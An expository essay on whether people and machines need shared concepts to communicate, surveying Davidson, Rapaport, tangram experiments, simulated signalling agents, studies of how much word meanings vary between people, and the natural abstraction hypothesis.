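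As Kabbach and Herbelot moved down the list to dimensions with less in common, the fit got worse at first but then improved again, even though the dimensions were by then almost unrelated. They call the top region agreement and the bottom region compatibility. For the American and Wikipedia texts, the worst fit came at about dimension 2,175, so most of the 10,000 dimensions were in the region of compatibility. Only about 225 dimensions fitted better than the best of the compatible ones. Kabbach and Herbelot reason that two speakers who needed more dimensions than that would do better to include some compatible ones. They conclude that communication may be a matter of "avoiding conflict, rather than maximizing agreement".

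The result depends heavily on words that occurred in only one of the texts. These made up 36% of the vocabulary of the American text and 62% of the vocabulary of the Wikipedia sample, but only 2% and 3% of the running words. When Kabbach and Herbelot removed them before computing the dimensions, compatibility almost disappeared. They take this to mean that compatibility comes from experiences unique to each speaker. They acknowledge that it could also be a quirk of the technique, which is known to be sensitive to empty cells in a table, but they think human minds probably have a similar feature.

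The models also never talked to each other. A small remaining distance between two sets of words shows that one arrangement can be laid over the other, but it doesn't show that two people could talk without a misunderstanding. The dog example is better evidence that compatible concepts can be enough, at least for small talk.

In *Language without shared meaning*, Kabbach and Herbelot (2022) go further in rejecting shared meaning, though they admit that their earlier study was not definite proof. They say that replacing identical concepts with similar ones "merely displaces the problem", because nobody has said how much similarity is enough. Two people can agree that kittens are cute without agreeing on the age at which a kitten becomes a cat. They also suggest that such differences may be useful, since a group whose members have varied concepts is more likely to come up with a new idea when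 it needs one. They have not tested this hypothesis about evolution.

### Similar enough for what?

A critic can ask how much similarity is enough, since things are always similar in some respect. People rate "chicken" and "rice" 0.68 in one collection of ratings that Kabbach and Herbelot used and only 0.14 in another. Neither number is wrong, because the first collection measures whether two things are related and the second measures whether they are the same kind of thing. Fodor and Lepore point out that the difference between similar things is often what matters. Manufacturers make imitation diamonds as much like real ones as they can, but someone who wants a diamond will not be satisfied with an imitation.

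The three agents who rated animals show that no single score can settle whether two agents are similar enough. Suppose a zoo asks A and C whether chickens and whales can share an enclosure. Both rate the pair 0.1 and say no, even though their ratings have a correlation of only 0.04. If the zoo instead tells A and B to house together any animals that they rate at 0.75 or above, A rates penguins and chickens 0.8 and puts them together. B rates them 0.7 and keeps them apart, although its ratings have a correlation of 0.99 with A's.

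So whether two concepts are similar enough depends on the task, which determines what similarities count and how close they have to be. But similarity is still meaningful without a task. We can measure how closely A's ratings match B's before anyone gives them a task, just as we can measure the weight at which a rope breaks before deciding what to hang from it.

Truth is a harder problem for the view. Fodor and Lepore give the example "Nixon is dead". Being in a coma on one's deathbed is rather like being dead, but the sentence isn't true if Nixon is in a coma. If "dead" referred only to something similar to being dead, we could no longer say exactly when the sentence was true. Holists would also again have difficulty explaining disagreement, because two people's claims would only resemble each other.

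The best answer is to apply similarity only to what is in people's heads and keep reference exact. Fodor and Lepore note that the proposals they know of either do this or don't discuss the matter. Two people arguing about whether dogs make good pets can then contradict each other, and they can follow each other's reasons to the extent that their conceptions are similar. If one pictures a chihuahua and the other a German shepherd, they may argue for some time before realizing that they have different sizes of dog in mind.

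## The view that speakers settle meanings as they talk

The two people arguing about dogs could clear up their misunderstanding if one asked how big the other's dog is. Some writers think understanding depends on adjustments like this. On their view, people don't need to bring the same meanings to a conversation, because they can settle what they mean as they talk.

### Understanding someone who uses the wrong word

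In Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775), Mrs Malaprop mixes up words that sound alike. She is proud of her "nice derangement of epitaphs", by which she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and the audience understands her. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* that the usual account of language can't explain this. On that account, people understand each other because they have already learned the same conventions for interpreting words, but nobody in the audience has learned that "epitaph" means "epithet".

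Davidson distinguishes a hearer's prior theory, which is how the hearer is prepared to interpret a speaker, from the hearer's passing theory, which is how the hearer actually interprets the speaker on a given occasion. He uses "theory" to mean a systematic method of getting from words to meanings, and he doesn't claim that people could state theirs. The speaker's prior theory is what the speaker believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the hearer to use.

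Someone who has never met Mrs Malaprop expects "epitaph" to mean an inscription on a tomb. With that meaning her remark is nonsense, and "epithet" sounds similar, so the hearer adopts a passing theory in which "epitaph" means "epithet". The change affects more than one phrase. If Mrs Malaprop went on to complain about a rude epitaph, the hearer would have to draw all the conclusions that usually follow from "a rude epithet". Her prior theory differed from the hearer's, but their passing theories now match. Davidson concludes that only passing theories have to match for people to understand each other.

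He thinks the same thing happens in ordinary talk. Hearers have to add to their theories whenever someone mentions a new baby or uses a new nickname. They also have different prior theories for different speakers. For example, you may know that one friend's "five minutes" means five minutes and another's means half an hour.

Speakers can't mean whatever they like, though. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you" to Alice and claims that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument". Davidson objects that Humpty Dumpty knew Alice couldn't interpret him that way, so he couldn't have meant it. But when a critic accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of sharing Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning, Donnellan could have ended his reply with "There's glory for you" and meant a nice knock-down argument, because his readers would have understood the allusion.

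According to Davidson, speakers and hearers need not share what they learned before the conversation, and what they do come to share they work out as they talk. He therefore concluded that there is "no such thing as a language", if a language is a set of shared rules that people learn and then apply. He also thought that arriving at a passing theory takes "wit, luck, and wisdom", and that nobody could give strict rules for doing it.

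Mrs Malaprop is a convincing example of people understanding each other without identical prior theories, but she doesn't show how far those theories can differ. Her audience can correct "epitaphs" only by taking "nice" and "of" in the usual way, and nobody could follow her if she misused every word. Davidson accepts that hearers rely on earlier learning, and that someone who asks a stranger for a cup of coffee can do little but assume the stranger will interpret the words in the standard way.

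Davidson also assumes that the hearer already has a mature set of concepts. The hearer knows what an epithet is and only has to attach a different word to it, much as the driver from the Midwest had to attach "next" to a different intersection. Davidson says that learning a word for a concept one doesn't yet have is a deeper matter. His argument therefore explains how people cope when they use words differently, but not how a child who lacks the concept of volume could come to understand an adult who has it.

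### Asking what someone meant

In *What Did You Mean by That?*, the American philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2002) deals more directly with people whose concepts differ. He is a holist and accepts Fodor and Lepore's point that if holism is true, no two people ever mean the same thing. But he denies that this prevents communication.

He quotes the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said in 1918 that it would be "absolutely fatal" if people meant the same things by their words. Someone who has walked along Piccadilly attaches a different meaning to its name than someone who has never been to London. If people could talk only when their meanings were the same, a traveller could never tell people at home what she had seen.

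Rapaport thinks that people can ignore small misunderstandings and reduce larger ones through negotiation. Suppose an English host asks an American guest to bring a pudding. She guesses that he wants something soft and creamy. To test the guess, she asks, "By 'pudding', do you mean the creamy kind?" The host says that any dessert will do, so she revises her belief about what he meant, and she remembers this the next time he invites her. Rapaport describes negotiation as a repeated cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it, revising beliefs and learning from the result.

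Fodor and Lepore could reply that the guest's question contains more words that she and the host don't share, such as "creamy", so negotiation could never start. But she only has to compare his answer with the one she expected, not her meanings with his, and she knows both answers. If his answer surprises her, she knows that something is wrong with her guess. An answer she expected is less reliable evidence that her guess is right, since it might also fit a wrong guess.

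Rapaport thinks small differences between speakers are harmless. He imagines two computer agents, Cassie and Oscar, whose networks are identical except that Cassie believes a certain object is red and Oscar has no such belief. Under strict holism, this difference changes the meaning of everything connected with the object or with redness. Oscar will miss some of what Cassie's words suggest to her, but this will rarely matter. Rapaport is relying on the view that similar concepts are enough, and that speakers can negotiate when they aren't.

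Negotiation may also help someone acquire a concept, a possibility Davidson left out of his account. Rapaport takes an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a physicist warns her child that electricity can give him a shock. The child may know only that there is something called "electricity", while his mother has a vast network of concepts connected with it. They can still talk about it, and the child's concept may become more definite as they do. A single conversation won't give him a physicist's understanding, so this kind of negotiation may take years.

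### Shapes that have no names

Psychologists have studied this process by giving people things to talk about that they have no ready-made words for. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used twelve black paper figures from the Chinese puzzle tangram, in which players make pictures from seven simple shapes. Many of the figures look vaguely like people. Eight pairs of students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each student with the same twelve figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

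In the first round, one director described a figure as looking like someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. In the second, he called it the person ice skating that has two arms. By the fourth, he called it just "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the number of turns they took fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers asked for more description of 36% of the figures in the first round and only 3% in the last. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later found the same pattern in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, where one pair went from 54 words for a figure to four.

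Descriptions might become shorter just because the director needs to say less when fewer figures are left. This did happen within the first round, where directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled. In the last round the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining figures shrank just as fast. By then, the pairs had names for the figures and used them however many figures were left.

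Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the names either. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if the listener could talk back. In another experiment, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had other people listen to everything a director and matcher said. These overhearers couldn't say when a description made no sense to them, and they placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did.

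A larger and more recent set of tangram games raises some doubt about how much replying to the director helps at the start. Bingham (2026) reports in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* that matchers who exchanged messages with the director chose wrongly 20% of the time in the first round, compared with 23% for those who stayed silent, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the matchers chose whether to reply, and they probably did so more often when the description was hard to follow, which would hide some of the benefit of replying.

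Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called the agreements that pairs reach "conceptual pacts". In their 1996 experiments, a director described pictures of everyday objects so that a partner could match them. When the set contained several shoes, the director had to say something like "loafer" to pick one out. When a later set contained only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but directors often kept saying "loafer". They were more likely to return to "shoe" if they had a new partner. If they had kept saying "loafer" only because repetition made the word come to mind more easily, changing partners should have made no difference.

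Bingham likewise describes pacts as agreements between particular partners, and notes that leading AI models have failed to form them as people do. Two people who have settled on "the ice skater" as the name for a figure may each have to find another name with someone else. Their pact doesn't require them to think of ice skating in the same way. One may think of the Olympics and the other of a frozen pond, as long as both see the same figure as a skater.

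### Agents that start without words

Everyone in the tangram experiments already spoke English. The Belgian researcher Luc Steels built artificial agents that began with neither words nor categories and had to create both. In his best-known experiment, the agents used robots with cameras to look at coloured shapes on a white board. They played a guessing game, which goes roughly like this:

1. The speaker chooses one of the shapes.
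2. It looks for a category that fits that shape and none of the others in view. If it has no such category, it makes one.
3. It says the word that it links most strongly with the category, or invents a word if it has none.
4. The hearer finds the category that it links with the word and points to the shape that fits.
5. If this is the right shape, both agents strengthen the links they used and weaken competing ones. If not, they weaken the links they used, and the speaker points to the right shape so that the hearer can guess again what the word means.

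An agent makes new categories by dividing up what its sensors measure. *Establishing Communication Systems*, an early simulation paper by the linguist Andrew Smith, illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can split the scale in half, then split the upper half at 0.75. If the scale measures brightness and the two shapes in view have values of 0.6 and 0.9, only the second split separates them. Agents that see different scenes need different splits, so they end up with different categories.

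Steels (1998) describes an earlier version in which the agents watched robots moving among obstacles, competitors and a charging station. The hearer counted a game as a success if the meaning it decoded fitted its own view of the scene. No agent had direct access to another's categories. Steels's *The Talking Heads experiment* describes the later version, which ran from 1999 to 2001 with robots in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London, Cambridge and elsewhere. Agents could move between robots over the Internet and new agents could join, yet they developed a shared vocabulary. People could also play against the agents and influence the words and categories the agents adopted.

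A shared vocabulary doesn't require shared categories. Suppose a speaker uses "wabo" to mean "on the left" and says it to pick out a small triangle on the left of the board. The hearer might take the word to mean "small" and still point to the triangle. They could keep succeeding until the speaker used "wabo" for a large shape on the left. The hearer would then point to something else, and both would have a reason to change the meaning they link to the word.

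Steels's agents could correct such mistakes because the speaker pointed to the right shape after a failure. Smith (2003), in *Evolving Communication through the Inference of Meaning*, removed this feedback. His simulated agents built concepts from their own experience and never found out whether they had understood each other. When an agent heard a word, it knew only which objects were present. It had to work out the meaning by tracking which of its concepts could fit each of the many times it heard the word.

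Under these conditions, success depended largely on how similar the agents' concepts were. Smith then had the agents assume, as many psychologists think children do, that different words have different meanings. If a child sees a spoon, a cup and a garlic press, knows the words for the first two and hears someone ask for the "press", she will probably reach for the third. Agents that made this assumption communicated well even when their concepts were very different.

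The assumption narrows down what an unfamiliar word could refer to. The hearer can then pick the right object using its own concept, which may be quite unlike the speaker's. This is evidence that agents with different concepts can coordinate without anyone to correct them. But the assumption is often false of human languages. The same animal can be a "poodle", a "dog" and a "pet", and a child who applied it strictly would refuse to call a poodle a dog.

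Other artificial agents negotiate more explicitly. Adrian (2019), in *A Computational Model for Mutual Intelligibility in Argumentation-Based Multiagent Systems*, designed pairs of programs that exchange definitions and examples and argue about them. Suppose one program has a concept that covers birds and bats, and the other has one that covers bats and all other mammals. The programs can resolve this overlap by replacing their two concepts with three: one for bats, one for birds and one for the remaining mammals.

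In Adrian's experiments, the programs could do this either for all their relevant concepts as soon as they met or only when a disagreement came up. Both strategies helped the programs understand each other better. But the programs agree only about the things they have to deal with together. Two programs that have agreed on how to classify birds, bats and other mammals may still disagree when they encounter a platypus.

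### When success hides a mismatch

Partners whose conversation goes well may not notice that they mean different things. Rapaport tells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists discussing a puzzling molecular structure. He thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense that way. He gave them a solution in those terms, and they understood it as chemistry. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that a listener who lets the conversation continue may only believe she has understood, or may be pretending.

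In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using only simulated agents. They were interested in mixed groups of humans and machines, whose members may perceive the world very differently, and they imitated an extreme difference in perception by putting the agents in separate rooms. One agent, the sender, saw either red or green and sent a signal. The other, the receiver, couldn't see the colour and had to open or close a switch that the sender couldn't see. Both then received the same reward or penalty. Neither knew beforehand which action went with which colour, and they took turns in the two roles.

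After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents were earning the maximum reward. Kondylidis and colleagues then checked whether the sender would have responded to its own signal as the receiver did. It nearly always would have in about 40% of the 1,000 runs, and almost never in another 40%.

Suppose, for example, that the agents get a reward for opening the switch when the colour is red and closing it when the colour is green. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B opens the switch when it receives "ba". But B sends "ba" for green, and A closes the switch when it receives "ba". Each agent sends a second signal for the other colour, and the receiver again responds correctly. Every round succeeds, although each agent sends "ba" for one colour and responds to it as if it meant the other.

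This arrangement causes trouble when a third agent, C, arrives. C would have to open the switch when A sends "ba" and close it when B does, but the agents don't record who sent a signal, so C can't respond correctly to both. In the simulations, pairs joined by a newcomer earned on average only 80% of the maximum reward, even after another 10,000 rounds. The runs that did badly were those in which the original pair had used their signals in opposite ways.

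When three agents all interacted from the start, they almost always came to use the signals in the same way, and they coped well when a fourth joined. This is because C has only one response to "ba", which has to suit both A and B, so A and B must use "ba" for the same colour. A's response to B's "ba" then also fits A's own use of it. The mismatches came back when two of the three agents never interacted, and in groups of four with similar restrictions, so group size alone doesn't prevent them.

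One could object that A and B don't misunderstand each other. Davidson's hearers have different theories for different speakers, and an agent that kept track of its partners could too. C could learn that "ba" means red from A and green from B, just as a person can learn that "football" means one game to an American friend and another to an English one. The tangram pairs and Brennan and Clark's directors behaved more like this than Kondylidis and colleagues' agents did. So the failure with newcomers depends partly on how simple the agents are.

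The mismatch could do harm even without a newcomer. Suppose A assumes that B interprets "ba" as A does. A would then infer that B closes the switch when the colour is red, and that doing so earns the reward. This is false, and A would find out only if it had to operate the switch after seeing the colour for itself. Rapaport says that differences with practical consequences will make the need for negotiation evident, but in this case the consequences might come before the need is evident.

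Mixed groups may have some protection from undetected misunderstandings if their members interact widely. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest detecting misunderstandings by using three agents that all interact with each other, since any other agent that succeeds with one of them can be expected to share their interpretations. Bingham also mentions work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who found that a person and a language model developing an artificial language together can produce a more human-like vocabulary than two language models do. Such a vocabulary should be easier for other people to learn, but the partners could still take its words to mean different things without noticing.

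Defenders of negotiation can reply that people have no better guarantee of future agreement. However many dogs two friends have agreed about, they might disagree about the next one. If understanding required such a guarantee, nobody would understand anyone. People can instead notice misunderstandings and sort them out, and they do this throughout their lives.

This is a good reply to the claim that negotiated meanings aren't real meanings, but it is less reassuring to someone deciding how far to trust a partner. Two cooks who mean different amounts by "a cup of flour" may not find out until they have ruined a cake, and a doctor and a nurse who mean different amounts by "a small dose" may not find out until a patient gets sick. Repeating the instruction back would catch a misheard word but not this mismatch. The nurse would do better to say how many milligrams she is about to give. Similarly,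 the bird system that believes birds are animals could ask its partner whether penguins fly before relying on it for anything except robins.

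## How much people differ in what they mean by common words

The nurse will ask how many milligrams are in a "small dose" only if she realises the doctor might mean something different by it. How often people need to ask such questions depends on how much their conceptions differ, which psychologists have started to measure. Their results also give us a standard for judging machines. If two neighbours have rather different conceptions of a penguin, a machine's conception isn't especially strange if it differs from one of theirs by the same amount.

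### Is a seal more like a penguin or a whale?

Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States through a website for small paid tasks. Half of them judged animals and the other half judged politicians, with ten names in each set. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine names. For each pair, they chose the name more like the target. They answered every question twice.

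People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. This is some evidence against Casasanto and Lupyan's suggestion that people build every concept afresh, though people gave both answers in the same sitting and might answer differently a year later.

Agreement between different people averaged only 50%, and ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the word. Marti and colleagues conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. These figures are hard to interpret. If a question has two possible answers, two random people will agree about half the time when opinion is evenly split and more often when it isn't, so 33% can't be a simple rate of agreement. But people clearly do disagree. *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, by Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, reports that 44% of people said a seal is more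 like a whale than a penguin, and the rest chose the penguin.

### From answers to a number of concepts

Disagreement alone doesn't show how many conceptions there are. There might be two camps, or everyone might be different. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the people who had judged the same word into groups, roughly as follows:

1. The model represents each person as a row of 36 choices and starts with everyone in one group.
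2. It goes through the people one at a time and assigns each to an existing group or a new one.
3. Larger groups are more likely to gain members, and new groups are unlikely. Before the model considers any answers, the chance that the hundredth person starts a new group is 1 in 100.
4. People are also more likely to join a group whose members gave similar answers. The model allows for as much inconsistency within a group as people showed when they answered the same question twice, so careless answers alone shouldn't create many new groups.
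5. The model repeats this hundreds of times and keeps track of how many groups it finds.

With up to about a hundred people per word, the model identified 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. So for at least one animal, two random people were more likely than not to share a conception by this measure.

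A hundred people may not include a member of every group. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest. If they have caught many species only once, they have probably missed others. A standard estimate is

total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into 10 groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The estimate is then 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14, which means that the sample probably missed around four groups.

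Marti and colleagues used a refined version of this formula that also accounts for groups with three and four members. Their counts and estimates ranged from about 5 to 50 variants, depending on the word, and they summarize this as at least ten to thirty variants for even common nouns. Some words for animals had fewer than ten. But 36 questions can't reveal every difference between people, so the true numbers may be higher.

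The count also depends on the method. *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures* reports a study in which native speakers of English and Chinese judged how strongly other words were associated with 42 English nouns. Nearly 69% of the nouns seemed to correspond to more than one concept. The rest seemed to correspond to only one, whereas Marti and colleagues' model gave almost no chance of a single concept for any word. Their finding that conceptions vary is therefore more reliable than their exact number of variants.

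### Different knowledge or different comparisons

Two people can know the same things about seals and still disagree about whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale. One may compare the animals by kind, since seals and whales are both mammals, and the other by how and where they live. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) tested this by asking, for example, whether a cow is more like a caribou, which is also a mammal, or a rooster, which also lives on a farm. Most participants relied heavily on kind, while others relied on it much less.

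In a second experiment with 80 people, those who compared animals by kind also tended to compare objects by kind, for example by saying that a train is more like a motorcycle than a platform. The correlation was only 0.33, but it suggests that some of the variation Marti and colleagues found comes from people's general habits of comparison. Someone with such a habit need not think of any particular animal in an unusual way.

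Marti and colleagues' other experiment is less open to this objection, because participants didn't have to make comparisons. The researchers had 16 people list adjectives for the same animals and politicians, then asked 1,000 others yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Each person answered the same 105 questions twice about each of two names, and their answers were 86% consistent. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting.

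The model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians, much as before. Marti and colleagues compared the counts word by word and report a similarity of 0.92 out of 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two unrelated lists of numbers in these ranges would typically score about 0.9 on their measure. The experiments found several conceptions of each name, but the names that vary most may differ between experiments. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may have the same conception of a seal but different conceptions of "graceful".

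People might also disagree because some cases are borderline, like the wide vessels in Labov's study. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), separated borderline cases from clear ones. They had 253 people use a slider to make cartoon faces look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Each person changed one feature and passed the face on to the next person. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in the faces.

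Raters disagreed most about whether the ambiguous faces were positive or negative overall. But when they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. So people's judgments differ even in clear cases, though these raters may all have agreed the faces were happy and disagreed only about how happy.

### Guessing how many people agree

Marti and colleagues also asked people to guess, for each similarity question, how many others out of 100 would give the same answer. People guessed about two thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%, and guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone shared. In the seal example, Lupyan and colleagues report that those who chose the whale thought 75% of people would too.

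Marti and colleagues call this a bias, but two thirds is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only her own answer. Suppose she starts by assuming that every possible split of opinion is equally likely. Her own answer is then weak evidence about which side is larger, and the standard calculation gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, that the next person will agree with her.

The guesses hardly changed from one question to the next, which is more worrying. People whose answers almost nobody shared still thought they were in the majority, so they would have had no reason to ask anyone "What do you mean?"

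### Abstract words

People can't point to an effect or a relationship as they can to a penguin. In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) studied whether this makes people's conceptions of abstract words vary more (this is not the Wang who designed NARS). They used 90 Chinese nouns, ranging from names of physical objects to words like "relationship". Twenty adults rated how the words' meanings were related, and Wang and Bi recorded the brain activity that each word produced. By both measures, people differed more when the words were more abstract.

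People disagree considerably even about concrete words. Lupyan and colleagues note that when two people sort such words by similarity, the correlation between their arrangements is rarely above 0.5.

The idea that abstract concepts vary more between people than concrete ones became widely accepted, and *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the typical features of abstract concepts. A larger set of brain recordings now casts doubt on part of the evidence. *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026) analysed three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants and 806 nouns in total. In all three, abstract nouns produced more consistent patterns of brain activity across people than concrete nouns did, even after allowing for how common the words were and how early people learn them. Mazurchuk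 and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts draw on social and emotional experience, so they need not be more private than concepts of things we can see.

This result doesn't contradict the ratings Wang and Bi collected. Two people's brains might respond to "fairness" in similar places even if the people disagree about what is fair. For now, the behavioural evidence that the meanings of abstract words vary more is better than the evidence from brain activity, but the ratings came from only 20 people.

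### Learning about appearance without seeing

People blind from birth lack the visual experience from which sighted people learn what most things look like. Comparing the two groups therefore shows how far a shared language can make up for different experience.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people who were born blind and 22 sighted people to judge how similar verbs were in meaning. Some of the verbs were about seeing, such as "peek", and others were about giving off light, such as "shimmer". Both groups distinguished staring, which is intense and lasts a while, from peeking, which is brief. The blind participants agreed with one another about verbs of touch more than the sighted participants did.

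The groups differed more when the questions were about particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The correlation between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

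The result for colour is surprising because colour is easy to put into words. Sighted participants could describe a group of polar bears, sheep and swans as "white", but their descriptions of shapes were long and varied. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour.

Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. This works for feathers on birds, but it can go wrong. For example, 30% of the blind participants said that elephants have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most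 blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily.

A person can also understand colour without knowing some facts about it. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour and gave similar reasons. People seem to learn how colour works from language more easily than they learn the colours of particular things.

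People can also know the same fact but judge similarity differently. Kim, Elli and Bedny cite an earlier study in which some blind people knew that bananas are yellow but gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging which objects were alike.

### Whether the differences cause misunderstandings

People who judge similarity and features differently have different conceptions, but this doesn't show that they refer to different things. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* notes that nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses. Celeste Kidd, one of Marti's colleagues, gives the example of people disagreeing about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. An externalist would add that this counts as a disagreement only because they are all talking about penguins.

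Other studies come closer to showing a difference in what a word applies to. Duan and Lupyan describe research on an American survey question: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" About half of the respondents counted only puffs they had inhaled. Some counted only cigarettes they had finished, while others counted any cigarette they had taken one puff of. Two people with the same history of sharing cigarettes at parties could therefore give opposite answers, and readers of the results couldn't tell that they had interpreted the question differently.

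Duan and Lupyan also tested whether differences in similarity judgments make communication harder. One participant saw a word and wrote three clues, such as "dark", "wings" and "nocturnal" for "bat", and another tried to guess the word. Pairs did slightly better if they were alike in how much they relied on what kind of thing something is when comparing things. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it appeared only when the researchers measured this habit with objects, not animals. The effect might be even smaller in ordinary conversation, where people can usually ask questions, because the guessers couldn't.

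Some differences are harder to overcome. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops that the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer runs for climate scientists and economists. He found that to the scientists, a "conservative" estimate of risk avoids exaggeration, while to the economists it allows for the worst outcome. A bank could therefore mistake a climate scientist's conservative estimate for the worst case and prepare for too little damage.

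In one workshop, De Meyer gave participants a purple lens to represent the scientists' concept of risk and a yellow one to represent the economists', and told them to keep track of which one applied to each speaker. This worked for about half an hour. Two hours later, the participants had forgotten that the word had two meanings.

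## Whether machines that learn by themselves arrive at human concepts

De Meyer's climate scientists and economists meant different things by "risk", even though they all had human brains and had grown up among other people. A neural network has neither a human brain nor a human upbringing. Its concepts should be very unlike ours if concepts depend mainly on the learner, but if they depend mainly on the world, a network that learns about the same world might end up with similar ones.

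### Summaries that any learner would find useful

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts from the idea that most details of a thing make no difference to what happens far away from it. For example, a kettle contains too many molecules to track, but someone in the next room who wants tea only needs to know roughly how much water there is and how hot it is. Wentworth thinks the concepts people ordinarily use are short summaries of this kind. Since physics determines which summaries work, regardless of who uses them, he expects many kinds of mind to learn approximately the same ones. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

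Wentworth adds that something like this must often be true for science to work. A physicist couldn't predict anything about a gas if she had to know where every molecule was. This is a good reason to think that useful summaries exist, but there might be several equally useful ones. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this distinction and argues that competing scientific schools count against there being only one natural theory of anything. Similarly, botanists and cooks classify tomatoes differently, and each classification is useful for its own purpose but not for the other's.

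Wentworth later applied the idea to language with David Lorell in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), which asks how two listeners, Alice and Bob, can both understand "the fox jumped" when each has a separate model of the world. Children can learn a word from a few examples, and sometimes from one. If a word could stand for any pattern in what a child sees, she would need more examples than there are atoms in the known universe to work out which one it was. So she must already have a fairly short list of candidates. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as a first attempt, that the candidates are clusters, or groups of things that are alike in several ways.

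Suppose Alice and Bob each sort flowers into clusters. Wentworth and Lorell show that their clusters will match if three conditions hold:

1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about new flowers.
2. Once you know a flower's cluster, one of its features tells you nothing more about the others.
3. You can tell which cluster a flower belongs to even if you ignore any one of its features.

The argument is roughly that Bob's cluster must be something the features have in common, because by the third condition you can work it out from different sets of features. By the second condition, Alice's cluster accounts for everything the features have in common, so you can work out Bob's cluster from Alice's. You can work out Alice's from Bob's by the same argument.

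To try this out, they ran a clustering program twice on measurements of about 150 irises, with different starting conditions. The cluster labels in each run carried about 1.57 bits of information, roughly the amount needed to pick one of three equally likely options. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so the two runs had found nearly the same clusters.

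This test was easy because Alice and Bob were the same program run on the same four measurements, which a person had chosen. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their model assumes shared features and that clusters are far too simple for most words. They also don't know how to extend the proof to agents whose predictions agree only approximately, as any two real agents' predictions would. They hope eventually to start from something more basic, a shared sense of which things are near each other in space and time.

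Human concepts may also come from people's need to talk to one another, which may lead them to favour ways of describing the world that are easy to pass on. A machine that learned alone wouldn't have this need. It might predict its surroundings very well using concepts that suited only its own sensors.

### Measuring whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues made a similar claim about neural networks and proposed a way to test it. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

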